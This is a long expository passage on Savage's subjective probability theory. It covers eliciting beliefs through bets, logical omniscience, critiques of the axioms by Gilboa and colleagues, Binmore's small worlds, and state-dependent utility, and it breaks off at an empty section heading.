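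He suspected that the trouble was closely connected with the difficulty of defining indifference. An ordinary voter answering the questions in the table may find the first three easy, but at the fourth she can't decide between the Democrat and 576 sequences. The interviewer tries 608 sequences, and she still can't decide.

Her two answers cannot both be ties. If she were indifferent between the Democrat and 576 sequences, and also between the Democrat and 608, then by transitivity she would be indifferent between 576 winning sequences and 608. But she would readily choose 608, which gives her 32 extra ways to win. So at least one of her hesitations is something other than indifference, and P1 does not allow for that.

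Savage proposed a test to tell whether a person is really indifferent between two acts. If the person is indifferent, adding a small bonus to one act, payable whatever happens, should make them choose that act. For the hesitating voter, an extra dollar on either the Democrat's side or the coin's side probably would not settle the matter. Savage thought the test somewhat circular, because whoever runs it must already know what counts as a small bonus for this person. He liked even less the idea of letting people report by introspection whether they had chosen haphazardly or from a definite feeling of preference. He wanted decisions to settle such questions, at least in principle.

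The interviewer could insist on an answer, and she would then give one, perhaps on a whim. The halving procedure can't correct a wrong answer, because it never returns to a range that it has discarded. Suppose that the person in the table had said "the coin" at the fourth comparison and answered every other question according to her preferences. The remaining range would have been 0.5 to 0.5625. She would then have preferred the Democrat in all six later comparisons, and that run of identical answers would have been the only sign of the error. The final range would have been 0.5615 to 0.5625, which is as narrow as the correct one but does not contain her probability.

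She also has little reason to think hard about the last few questions. If her probability is 0.58, choosing the wrong bet at the tenth comparison lowers her chance of winning by less than 0.001, or about nine cents when the prize is $100. An interviewer who stopped when she began to hesitate would report a range, such as 0.56 to 0.62, which would describe her opinion better than the number he would get by insisting. He could not learn from more questions whether she has an exact preference that she can't detect or has yet to form one.

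### Real and imagined choices

So far the interviewer has offered real bets, the most demanding of the three ways of questioning a person that Savage compares.

The simplest way to find a person's probabilities is to ask which of two events the person thinks more probable. Savage rejected the argument that this is the only way, which held that the answer is inside the person's head and so we must rely on their report, as we do with dreams. He reported that many statistical theorists doubted whether "more probable to me than" was clear enough to need no further analysis. Even if it was, a state of mind that affected only what people said in interviews would be irrelevant to a theory of decision. If it also affected other behaviour, an experimenter could in principle test for it by observing that behaviour.

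The behavioural method, which Savage illustrated with the two eggs, is to offer a person an actual choice and see what they do. This takes a lot of time and money, and may raise moral and even legal questions. In one experiment he describes, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee made sure that every subject would end up with more money than they started with, but kept this secret so that the subjects would treat the bets as real.

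The method of asking what the person *would* do if offered the choice falls between the two. Savage considered it a compromise between economy and rigour for an experimenter testing whether people obey the theory, but exactly right for people who want to check their own decisions. With this method, a person can work through the table in the halving procedure alone, without an interviewer or money. But they have to predict their own choices, and someone who would hesitate over a real bet is unlikely to find the prediction easier.

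Real choices have a further problem, which money does not solve. Savage imagines a man on a hot day who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If he is offered all three, he chooses the swim, and the experimenter learns nothing about how he ranks the other two. Asking him to choose between them afterwards doesn't help, because he is already entitled to a swim. He would be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer, and he may rank those differently.

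The economist and statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested a solution to Savage. The man ranks all three options, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man gets whichever he ranked higher. If he prefers the shower but ranks the beer above it, this makes a difference only if the experimenter draws those two, and then the man gets the beer when he would rather have the shower. The same goes for any other false ordering, so he does best to list his true one. The argument requires that he regard each of the three draws as possible and that his tastes not depend on which draw occurs. Savage thought that a well-designed draw would satisfy both conditions for everyone except very superstitious people.

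If the interviewer used the same device for the ten comparisons, recording the person's answers and then drawing one comparison at random to pay out, the person would have a reason to lie, because her answers determine which questions come next. If the person in the table has a probability of 0.58 and answers truthfully, her overall chance of winning the prize is about 0.60. Suppose she instead claims at the second comparison that she would rather bet on the Democrat than on 768 sequences. From then on, the interviewer offers her between 769 and 896 winning sequences. She accepts the coin every time, and her overall chance of winning rises to about 0.74.

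The interviewer can prevent this by fixing all the questions in advance. She would state a choice for every number of winning sequences from 1 to 1,023, and he would then draw one of the questions at random. No answer would affect any other question, so she would have nothing to gain by lying. But each question would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting, and a mistake on the one nearest to her true probability would cost her, on average, less than a hundredth of a cent.

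### Acts that nobody could offer

Most of the acts that the theorem ranks cannot be arranged, unlike a bet on a presidential election. The reason is clearest when the person is uncertain about the effects of their own actions.

*Rationality of Belief* gives the example of Mary, who leaves her job for another. A state in a model of her decision would have to specify her salary in each job a year from now, her colleagues, how secure each employer is, and much else. It would also have to specify how her actions affect these things. For example, promotion may be practically guaranteed with one employer, while with the other it may depend on how hard she works.

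A simplified version of this decision has two actions, staying and moving, and three outcomes: promotion, no change and dismissal. A state is defined by the outcome each action would have. In one state, staying leads to no change and moving leads to promotion. In another, both lead to dismissal. Each of the two actions has three possible outcomes, so there are 3² = 9 states.

An act can assign any of the three outcomes to each of the nine states. Counted the same way as the cook's 36 acts, Mary's acts number 3⁹ = 19,683, and she can perform only two of them. P1 requires her to rank all 193,700,403 pairs of acts, but an observer who watches her choose sees her preference in only one pair. With three actions and four outcomes, there are 64 states and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ acts. *Rationality of Belief* concludes that the vast majority of the choices that Savage's theory assumes are unobservable "even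 in principle".

Many of these acts assign a state an outcome that neither of Mary's actions would produce there. For example, one act gives her a promotion even in the state in which both staying and moving would get her dismissed. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* calls such acts incoherent. Suppose we keep only the acts that give Mary, in each state, an outcome that one of her two actions would have there. Both actions have the same outcome in three states, so each of those states allows one outcome, while each of the other six allows two. That leaves 2⁶ = 64 of the 19,683 acts. The note considers three ways of dealing with incoherent acts and finds each unsatisfactory, because each limits what an experimenter can learn about beliefs from choices.

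The halving procedure doesn't need all these acts. It uses only bets for a single prize on the 2⁹ = 512 events, but somebody has to be able to tell who has won each bet. If Mary moves, people will find out only what moving led to, not what staying would have led to, so her choice settles bets on only 2³ = 8 of the 512 events. Nobody could pay out a bet that she would have been promoted if she had stayed, although she may need to know that probability to decide whether to move.

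This objection is much weaker in the umbrella and election examples, where the person's choice doesn't affect the event and everybody will learn the result. *Rationality of Belief* accepts that the theory has a clear observable meaning in simple experiments, such as drawing balls from an urn. In other settings, an observer often can't tell which states the person has in mind, and the same choice fits many models.

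A person may also be unable to think through all the states. A contract with thirty conditions, each of which may or may not be met, has 2³⁰ states, or more than a billion. Savage conceded that nobody could choose a policy for their whole life by considering every state, and that even planning a picnic this way was "utterly beyond our power". He therefore applied the theory to small worlds, simplified descriptions that leave out most distinctions between states.

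### A remote digit of π

The last difficulty remains even when the bet is simple and easy to settle. Suppose an interviewer offers $100 if some remote decimal digit of π that nobody present has worked out is a 7. A sensible person would treat the ten digits alike. She would rather bet on a 7 than on 102 of the 1,024 sequences, but would rather bet on 103 sequences than on a 7. The procedure therefore puts her probability between 0.0996 and 0.1006, which seems reasonable.

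According to the theory, this answer is a mistake. The digit follows from the definition of π, so it is the same in every logically possible state. If it is a 7, the bet pays $100 in every state, so it is the same act as receiving $100 for certain, and the person must value it accordingly. If the digit is not a 7, the bet is the same act as receiving nothing. The theory therefore permits only a probability of 1 or 0, and she can find out which is right only by calculating the digit.

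In a 1967 article, *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*, Savage pointed out that a person offered a bet of this kind would have to calculate the digit to obey the theory fully, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The theory assumes that the person knows every logical consequence of what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience. This assumption affects much more than mathematics. For example, whether White can force a win from a given chess position is also a matter of logic, and chess players are constantly uncertain about it.

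Savage had seen the problem in 1954. He observed that anyone who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply would not need to study mathematics. He also considered treating calculation as an act that uses resources, so that the person could decide whether it was worth doing. But that decision may require another calculation, which the person would also have to decide whether to do, and he suspected that any formal attempt would lead to an infinite regress. When the mathematician George Pólya sketched a theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures, Savage doubted that it could ever be fully formal, though de Finetti was more optimistic.

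In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, Ian Hacking (1967) proposed replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit doesn't know that it isn't a 7, or a 3, so for her there are ten possibilities. She can give each a probability of 0.1, and these add up to 1 as required. A guaranteed loss counts against her only if what she knows is enough to reveal it. When she later works out the digit, her probabilities change because she has learned something, even though she has observed nothing new.

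This lets the halving procedure run as it would for rain, but it weakens the test of consistency. A person who has not noticed that two events exclude each other can give each a probability of 0.6 without breaking any rule. Under Hacking's proposal, that elementary oversight would be as excusable as not having calculated a digit.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012), in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, keep the strict standard and measure how far a person falls short of it. On their approach, a probability of 0.1 for the digit is incoherent, but incoherence comes in degrees. The degree depends on how large a loss someone could guarantee by betting against the person, relative to the stakes. Suppose the digit is 7. Someone who gives 7 a probability of 0.1 would charge ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7, and so is logically certain to lose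 90 cents. Someone who has calculated far enough to rule out five other digits, and considers the remaining five equally likely, would charge 20 cents and lose 80.

Under Hacking's proposal, neither person is at fault as long as each has used what they know. Measuring incoherence has the advantage of crediting the second person for the extra work. But someone who has not done the calculation cannot use this measure to find out how far they fall short, because finding the guaranteed loss requires knowing the digit. Hacking's answer is therefore more useful for recording what a person thinks before calculating.

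## Do the axioms help someone whose preferences are not yet settled?

Someone who has to judge the chance of a war cannot calculate it as they could a remote digit of π, and they may have no settled preferences between bets on it either. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue that Savage's axioms give such a person very little help, and that obeying them is not always the most rational thing to do.

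### Bob and the bets on war

The argument in *Rationality of Belief* starts from two ways of understanding a preference. A raw preference is an instinctive tendency to choose one thing over another, as when somebody takes chocolate cake instead of broccoli without thinking. A reasoned choice comes only after thought, which most people would need before choosing between $10 if the Democrats win both houses of Congress and $5 if the Republicans do.

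People can sometimes learn what they believe from their raw preferences. A driver who fastens her seat belt only on the highway may notice the habit and infer that she thinks a serious accident is more likely there than in town. Savage's construction also goes from choices to probabilities.

Bob cannot work from preferences to probabilities. Suppose someone asks him to choose between $5 for certain and a bet that pays $100 if a nuclear war breaks out in Asia in the next five years and nothing otherwise. If his utility is proportional to money, he should take the bet only if his probability of war is above 0.05. He has no instinctive preference between the two options, and Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler think it would be irrational to have one. He has to judge the probability of war before he can rank the options, so an interviewer can't use his ranking to find a probability he hasn't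 yet judged.

An economist might define Bob's preferences by his choices. Bob either bets on war or doesn't, whether or not he has thought about it, so completeness is then true by definition. But this gives no reason to expect that the choices he makes by default will satisfy the other axioms or seem rational to anyone, including Bob.

### Getting one preference from another

To persuade Bob either way, an adviser has to give him reasons, and several of Savage's axioms can serve as reasons. If Bob has a reason to prefer f to g and a reason to prefer g to h, then by transitivity he has a reason to prefer f to h. Under P2, P3 and P4, a preference he already has likewise supports another.

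Completeness, by contrast, requires Bob to rank every pair of acts but gives him no reason to rank any pair one way rather than the other. *Rationality of Belief* therefore treats completeness as raising the question of how Bob should rank the acts, which the other axioms help to answer.

Bob can settle a few of his preferences without any opinion about how likely war is. A war in the next two years would also be a war in the next five, so he should like a bet on the longer period at least as much as one on the shorter. But every conclusion of this kind is compatible with giving war a probability of 0.01 or 0.6.

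The reasons may also conflict. P2, applied to one of Bob's preferences, might support f over g, while transitivity, applied to two others, supports g over f. Bob could resolve all such conflicts in keeping with the axioms by choosing a probability and a utility function and ranking every act by expected utility. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler know of no other procedure that is sure to do this, but this one requires Bob to have his probability of war first.

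### Cydophines and abordites

Bob at least knows something about war. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) consider a person who knows nothing about the question. A university advertises a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". The words might refer to enzymes, to grammatical structures in an ancient language or to objects in algebra. Before the talk, somebody asks a member of the audience for the probability that all cydophines are abordites.

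She could say 72.3% and bet accordingly without violating any axiom. Gilboa and colleagues nevertheless think it irrational to pick a number arbitrarily and insist that it is the probability. Even one half, which seems neutral, runs into problems when somebody also asks about semi-cydophines and super-abordites.

The same objection applies when much more is at stake. A public health official has to decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may also cause some, and nobody knows the probabilities. If the official makes up probabilities and maximises expected utility, the decision will be coherent, but the official will have no good answer for a bereaved parent who asks where the probabilities came from.

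Gilboa and colleagues compare Savage's axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally. A person can satisfy that principle by treating everybody equally badly, so morality must require more. Similarly, they argue that rationality requires external coherence, meaning agreement with data and scientific reasoning, as well as the internal coherence the axioms describe.

The student who fails his exams and blames his professors has only internal coherence. The Bayesian approach represents his uncertainty by a single probability measure and revises it by Bayes's rule. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, the rule is

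P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Suppose the student thinks that a supremely gifted economist would fail an exam with probability 0.01, and anyone else with probability 0.5. If his prior probability of being gifted is 1, then P(E) is 0.01, and his new probability is 0.01 × 1/0.01 = 1. It will stay at 1 however many exams he fails. If his prior had been 0.99, it would have dropped to about 0.66 after one failure and 0.04 after a second, assuming that the exams are independent. The axioms permit both priors.

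*Rationality of Belief* ranks beliefs on three levels. The most rational are those a person can justify by evidence. Below them are beliefs that lack such justification but do not conflict with the evidence, such as a hunch about a stranger. Beliefs that the evidence contradicts, like the student's, are irrational. A probability for cydophines would be at the middle level at best, and the person would do better to admit that she has no idea.

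### The opinion that comes before all the evidence

In practice, Bob should read the news before he answers. But economists often apply Savage's theory to states that describe everything that could matter, including what information a person will receive. In that case, evidence can help Bob reach his later probabilities, but not the prior from which they follow. Suppose he reads that two countries have moved troops to their border. Whether he would read this was one of the uncertain facts, so his prior must be the probability he held before he read it. By the same argument, it must be the probability he held before he learned anything else that bears on the question.

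Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler conclude in *Rationality of Belief* that the Bayesian approach lacks "the self-help tools necessary to become Bayesian if one isn't already". But they do not object to assigning probabilities to a limited set of states, especially if the person has met similar problems before. They also point out that Bayesians in statistics and philosophy do not usually insist on states that describe everything.

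### Five tosses of a coin

The axioms can show a person that two of their opinions conflict, even if they cannot give the person an opinion. Savage imagines someone who considers all 32 possible results of five coin tosses equally probable, but who thinks that getting at least four heads is more probable than getting heads on both of the first two tosses.

Five results have exactly four heads and one has five, so the probability of at least four heads is 6/32. If the first two tosses are heads, the other three can fall in 2³ = 8 ways, so the probability of starting with two heads is 8/32. The person has therefore ranked the less probable event higher.

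Most people would correct the ranking and keep the 32 equal probabilities. But suppose the person suspects that the coin is bent and lands heads two times in three, whatever happened on the other tosses. Then the probability of at least four heads is 112/243 (about 0.46), and the probability of heads on the first two tosses is 4/9 (about 0.44). The original ranking was then right, and the mistake was to treat the 32 results as equally probable.

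Either correction restores coherence, as do infinitely many others, and Savage admitted that his theory "gives no guidance for choosing" among them. He thought that people give up opinions they feel unsure of to keep those they feel sure of, and that in a real case something outside the formal example, such as a look at the coin, would usually decide which correction to make. He complained that neither his theory nor any other device he knew made the difference between "sure" and "unsure" less vague.

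Savage considered measuring sureness by giving probabilities to probabilities. Suppose the walker thinks it equally likely that her probability of rain "should" be 0.2 or 0.4. Max Woodbury pointed out to him that the two levels reduce to one, because averaging the two values gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The walker is left with an ordinary probability of 0.3, the same kind of single number she was trying to improve on. There would also be no obvious reason to stop at the second level.

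Savage regarded the lack of guidance as a limitation that probability shares with logic. If a person's beliefs contradict one another, logic requires them to change something but does not settle what, and people do not consider this a defect of logic. This seems a fair defence of the axioms as a test of consistency, but it does not make them a method for forming opinions. Savage himself found it somewhat disappointing that they did not improve on logic in this respect.

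Economists have begun to consider the same kind of test for machines. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train large language models. One test, based on de Finetti's idea of a sure loss, asks a model for the probabilities of related events, such as rain and no rain, and calculates how much it would be certain to lose by betting on its answers. A developer could use this figure as a penalty in training without finding out whether it rained. Another test, based on a counterpart of Savage's theorem for finite sets of choices, checks whether one probability measure and one utility function could explain a model's investments. Consistency may be useful for more than its own sake, since Andrews cites research in which more consistent models also made more accurate forecasts. But the sure-loss penalty is zero whenever the answers are coherent,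 so it would not correct a model whose probabilities add up but are badly wrong about the weather. Andrews therefore presents these penalties as an addition to other training and evaluation, which would have to supply the evidence about rain.

### De Finetti's reply

De Finetti thought that the rules of probability could help people work out their probabilities as well as catch mistakes. In a passage that Savage quotes, de Finetti says that the rules are useful because people cannot always estimate a probability directly. He says the practical purpose of the rules is to reduce a difficult evaluation to others that are easier and more precise.

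For example, someone may have no idea how likely it is that at least two people in a room of 23 share a birthday. But they may be happy to treat each person's birthday as equally likely to be any of 365 days, whatever the other people's birthdays are. The probability that all 23 birthdays differ is then

365/365 × 364/365 × … × 343/365 ≈ 0.49,

so the probability of a shared birthday is about 0.51. The person began with easy opinions about single birthdays and ended with an opinion that they did not have before.

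Most everyday questions do not break up so neatly, but the method can still help. Suppose a traveller wants to know how likely she is to miss a connecting train. Her first guess is one in three. She has taken the first train many times and knows that it is late about one day in five. If it is late, she thinks she will miss the connection with probability 0.7, and if it is on time, with probability 0.05. Her probability of missing it should therefore be

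0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18.

This is inconsistent with her first guess. She has good reason to trust the calculation more, because it uses her experience of the first train. It is also fairly robust. If she thinks anything from 0.5 to 0.9 would be reasonable in place of 0.7, the result varies only from 0.14 to 0.22.

The statistician Glenn Shafer and the psychologist Amos Tversky studied such ways of breaking up a question, which they called designs. In *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment* (1985), they argue that how confidently and precisely people can answer a question depends on how they have organised their knowledge. One design may be better than another simply because people can make a reasonable attempt at the questions it involves.

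De Finetti's method therefore helps people apply what they already know to the question they face. It helps Bob much less. Suppose he assumes that a nuclear war could arise only from a serious crisis, and multiplies the probability of a crisis by the probability that a crisis would lead to nuclear war. If he thinks that anything from 0.2 to 0.6 is reasonable for the first number and anything from 0.01 to 0.2 for the second, the product could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.12. The sure $5 is better at the low end of that range, and the bet on war is better at the high end. Still, he now has two narrower questions, and may know where to look for evidence on each. In the case of cydophines and abordites, the audience knows nothing about any part of the question.

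### Small worlds

Savage's defenders can say that he intended his theory for small worlds, not for questions about everything. The umbrella decision, for example, has two states, and "rain" covers drizzle, thunderstorms and everything in between.

Savage's son Sam, in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), explains that his father's approach applied only where people could list every situation they might face and the chance of each. He was answering John Kay and Mervyn King, who complain in their book *Radical Uncertainty* that economists have applied the theory far beyond such cases. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, likewise observed that most applications involve small worlds and "not the fate of the whole universe".

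A small number of states is not enough, however. The question about cydophines has only two, yes and no, and the person still has nothing to base a probability on. On Binmore's stricter account in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), a world is small only if the person can consider in advance every piece of information they might receive and what they would think after receiving it.

This also explains where, on Binmore's reading, Savage thought priors come from. A person starts with gut feelings, including feelings about what they would believe if they learned various things. These feelings will probably be inconsistent, so the person adjusts them until they are consistent, relying most on the feelings they trust most. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had summarised Savage's view similarly in 1957, as making snap judgements, checking them for consistency, modifying them and checking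 again. Savage did this himself in Paris, revising his answers to some questions about gambles after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they were inconsistent.

Suppose that Alice is thinking of buying a used car and wonders whether the gearbox is faulty. A mechanic is going to inspect it. She writes down four probabilities:

| Judgement | First impression | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
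| The mechanic will report a fault | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The gearbox is faulty, if he reports a fault | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The gearbox is faulty, if he reports no fault | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The gearbox is faulty, before any inspection | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Her first impressions conflict, because the first three imply that the gearbox is faulty with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. She could simply raise the last number to 0.41. But on reflection she decides that a good mechanic would seldom miss a fault, so she lowers the 0.2 to 0.05. She also decides that few cars of this age have a fault to report, so she lowers the 0.3 to 0.2. The probability of a fault is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

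Alice's prior of 0.22 came from her judgements about what she would believe after the inspection. In the usual Bayesian procedure, a person starts with the prior and calculates the later probabilities from it. In Binmore's version, Bayes's rule is a book-keeping device that saves Alice from remembering all her adjusted judgements separately.

This is the most helpful account of how a person might use Savage's theory to form an opinion, because it gives Alice something to do. But she settled on 0.22 rather than 0.41 because she trusted what she knew about mechanics and old cars more than her first impressions, not because consistency required it. Somebody else could adjust the same four numbers differently and be just as consistent. The process also relies on the distinction between sure and unsure opinions, which Savage could not make precise.

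The process also has to cover everything that might happen. Suppose the mechanic finds no fault, but the police arrive and tell Alice that the car is stolen. If she had never thought of this, her adjusted probabilities do not account for it. She then needs a new list of states, because Bayes's rule only revises probabilities she already has. Binmore thinks this happens all the time in science. Nobody could have expected Newton to consider whether velocities near the speed of light simply add up.

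He also doubts that scientists should always put consistency first. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity are inconsistent where they overlap. They still use both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain and they would lose too much by giving one up.

### An argument by analogy

*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) argues that if a person has to use so much judgement before the theorem applies, the resulting calculation may deserve less authority than Savage gave it. By then, many experiments had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates. The usual defence was that this did not matter, because the postulates describe how people should choose. Shafer replied that Savage's case for the postulates depends on assumptions that the experiments had refuted.

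On Shafer's alternative view, people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small world itself while analysing a problem. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, which compares the person's situation to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. When Alice gives a fault in the gearbox a probability of 0.22, she is comparing the purchase to drawing a ticket from a box in which 22 of every 100 tickets stand for a faulty gearbox. Shafer holds that such an argument may or may not be convincing, and that a different kind of argument is sometimes better.

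Alice's comparison is reasonable, because she knows something about how often cars of that age break down. Comparing the question about cydophines to the toss of a fair coin is much less convincing, because a gambler knows how the coin works, while the audience doesn't know what the words in the question mean.

The theorem proves that anyone who satisfies the postulates already chooses as such a gambler would, so a follower of Savage could object that the comparison is more than an analogy. But the theorem applies only to someone with a complete set of preferences, which Bob does not yet have. He still has to decide whether to arrange his preferences like a gambler's, and how apt the comparison is gives him good reason to do so or not.

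### Which axiom would the critics give up?

The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley argued that, since Bayesian probability follows from axioms, its critics should say which axiom they reject. *On rereading Savage* (2021) repeats this challenge.

For bets about cydophines, Gilboa and colleagues would give up completeness and decline to rank the bets. They are more reluctant to do this for a question such as whether the US president six years from now will be a Democrat, because people will have to make decisions that depend on the answer. In that case they would accept completeness, "with a heavy sigh", and consider giving up P2.

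Suppose that a woman would rather bet on either side of a fair coin than on either party. No probability measure fits these preferences, because heads and tails each have a probability of one half, and the two parties cannot both have less than that if one of them must win. To see how she violates P2, take the four combinations of party and coin as the states:

| Bet | Democrat, heads | Democrat, tails | Republican, heads | Republican, tails |
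|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | wins | loses | wins | loses |
| Democrat | wins | wins | loses | loses |

The two bets have the same result in the first column and the same result in the last. Under P2, changing those shared results should not affect her preference. If we make both bets lose in the first column and win in the last, the bet on heads becomes a bet on the Republican, and the bet on the Democrat becomes a bet on tails. Since she preferred heads to the Democrat, she should now prefer the Republican to tails, but she doesn't.

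Gilboa and colleagues accept that this is a drawback, but they think it may be less irrational than inventing a probability and taking it seriously. They add that, to follow the argument, she has to imagine a single world in which both bets are settled together, although she will make only one of them. They find P2 more persuasive when the states are given in the problem, like the colours of the balls in an urn.

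Defenders of the axioms also argue that people who violate them will lose money. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the item they started with and less money. *Rationality of Belief* replies that such a person would notice long before going bankrupt. A subtler version of the argument appeals to evolution, which might eliminate creatures that choose badly. But evolution needs situations that repeat, and in those people can usually learn the probabilities from experience. Evolution may well have prepared people to judge whether meat is rotten, but less obviously to judge the risks of global warming.

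A better defence is that people have to act even when they cannot justify a probability. Leaving out the vaccine is as much a decision about babies' lives as including it. An expected-utility calculation can at least show what the decision depends on. Suppose that the vaccine would cause two deaths, and that without it the virus would kill forty babies if it spread and none if it did not. If every death counts equally, the official should include the vaccine when the probability that the virus will spread is above 2/40, or 0.05. The official therefore does not need an exact probability, only enough evidence to tell whether it is above 0.05.

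This kind of help is unavailable when the evidence is consistent with probabilities on both sides of the threshold. Gilboa and colleagues describe a US administration that is considering war against a country suspected of producing nuclear weapons. The experts disagree, and the best decision if the probability is 90% differs from the best decision if it is 20%. The administration could keep the peace by default, but that favours the status quo merely because it is the status quo. It could plan for the worst case, but that violates P2. Or it could settle on 90% and satisfy every axiom, but it could not explain why it chose 90% rather than 20%.

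## Is the probability in the theorem what the person believes?

Suppose a person has a complete set of preferences that satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Exactly one probability measure fits these preferences if we describe the person as maximising expected utility and as giving each consequence the same utility in every state. If we drop either part of this description, other measures fit the same preferences equally well.

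### Two walkers who make the same choices

On a day when the walker thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 7 and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 5, using the utilities from her umbrella decision. A second walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.8. Rainy days depress her, so what happens on them matters less to her. Her utilities are 0.625 times the first walker's if it rains and 2.5 times if it is dry.

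| Walker and act | Utility if it rains | Utility if it is dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, carry | 6 | 8 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 |
| First, leave | 0 | 10 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Second, carry | 3.75 | 20 | 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 20 = 7 |
| Second, leave | 0 | 25 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5 |

The totals agree because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, so a consequence with utility u for the first walker adds 0.5u to either woman's total in either kind of weather. The two women therefore rank every possible act the same way, including acts nobody will ever offer them.

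The same trick works for other probabilities. If p fits a person's preferences with utility u, choose any measure q that gives positive probability to every state to which p does. Then let the utility of consequence x in state s be

v(x, s) = (p(s)/q(s)) × u(x).

Since q(s) × v(x, s) = p(s) × u(x), all expected utilities stay the same. The second walker could have given rain a probability of 0.999.

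This is a case of state-dependent utility, in which the value of a consequence varies with the state in which the person receives it. It is compatible with P3 (stable tastes) and P4 (beliefs independent of prizes), because both postulates restrict only preferences, and the second walker's preferences are identical to the first's. Multiplying all her rainy-day utilities by 0.625 does not change their order, so P3 holds. It also reduces the value of a penny prize and a dollar prize in the same proportion, so P4 holds. Savage's construction then gives both women a probability of 0.5 for rain, which is wrong for the second.

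### The husband of a sick woman

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) gives the best-known example. A man loves his wife, who is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He may think her chances are even, yet prefer to bet $100 on her survival rather than on a fair coin, because money would mean much less to him if she died.

Savage conceded the difficulty in his reply, but hoped to keep the theory by describing consequences so that their value did not depend on the state. He was willing to imagine here that the wife dies medically and yet returns to her husband in good health. This is like the refreshing swim at a picnic with no water, but seems even harder to take seriously. An observer of the husband's actual bets on the operation would learn nothing about how he ranks such a miracle.

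In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers four ways the husband might react to his wife's death. In each case, $x has a utility of x if she survives.

| If she dies, he becomes | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she dies | Probability his bets imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | None, because P4 fails |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | None, because P3 fails |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
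| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Which event the cautious husband prefers to bet on depends on the size of the prize. Suppose an event has probability 0.1 and can happen only if his wife survives. He would rather win $100 if this event happens than if she dies, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. But he would rather win $9 if she dies, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. No ranking of the two events by probability is consistent with both choices.

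The ascetic would give up money if his wife died, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death. Baccelli says he violates only P3, but he also violates P7. He likes $100 for certain at least as much as getting either $100 or nothing for certain, yet he would rather get $100 only if she lives than get $100 for certain. This agrees with Hartmann's later proof that P3 follows from the other six postulates, so anyone who violates P3 must violate another postulate.

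In these two cases an observer at least has a warning that something is wrong. The devastated and downhearted husbands, however, satisfy all the postulates, so the observer gets a definite but false probability. This could matter a great deal if the husband is a surgeon whose wife wants his honest opinion before she agrees to the operation. Baccelli gives a similar example of a local expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election, but considers her victory such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to him afterwards. The expert will therefore never pay anything for a bet on her winning, and someone who infers his beliefs from his bets will conclude that he thinks her victory impossible.

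Once we allow for state-dependent utility, we can learn very little about a person's beliefs from their preferences. According to Baccelli, even when all of Savage's postulates hold, we can safely conclude only that the person gives some positive probability to each event that is not null. Ramsey's method has the same problem, because it also assumes that a prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens.

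### Dollars and yen

It may not even be clear which consequences are the same in every state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example in which the states are exchange rates between two currencies.

Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 400 yen tomorrow, and a trader values money by its worth in dollars. She is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if the rate is 100 yen and one that pays a dollar if the rate is 400 yen. If a dollar counts as the same consequence in both states, her probability for each rate is 0.5.

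An observer in Tokyo offers her bets in yen. At the first rate 100 yen are worth a dollar, and at the second they are worth 25 cents, so she values 400 yen at the second rate as much as 100 yen at the first. If a yen counts as the same consequence in both states, her probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Both observers have followed Savage's method, and each finds a utility that does not vary with the state. They disagree about her probabilities because one takes fixed dollar amounts as the constant acts and the other takes fixed yen amounts.

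Someone trying to infer her own beliefs from her choices should therefore look for a prize that would be worth about the same to her in every state. If she is betting on rain, a few dollars will usually do. For the husband there may be no such prize. Even when there is one, she has to know how much she would value it in each state, and she cannot learn this from her choices. The payments that statisticians use to get truthful reports generally rely on the same assumption, that the money is worth as much to the person in one state as in another.

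### Asking about imaginary lotteries

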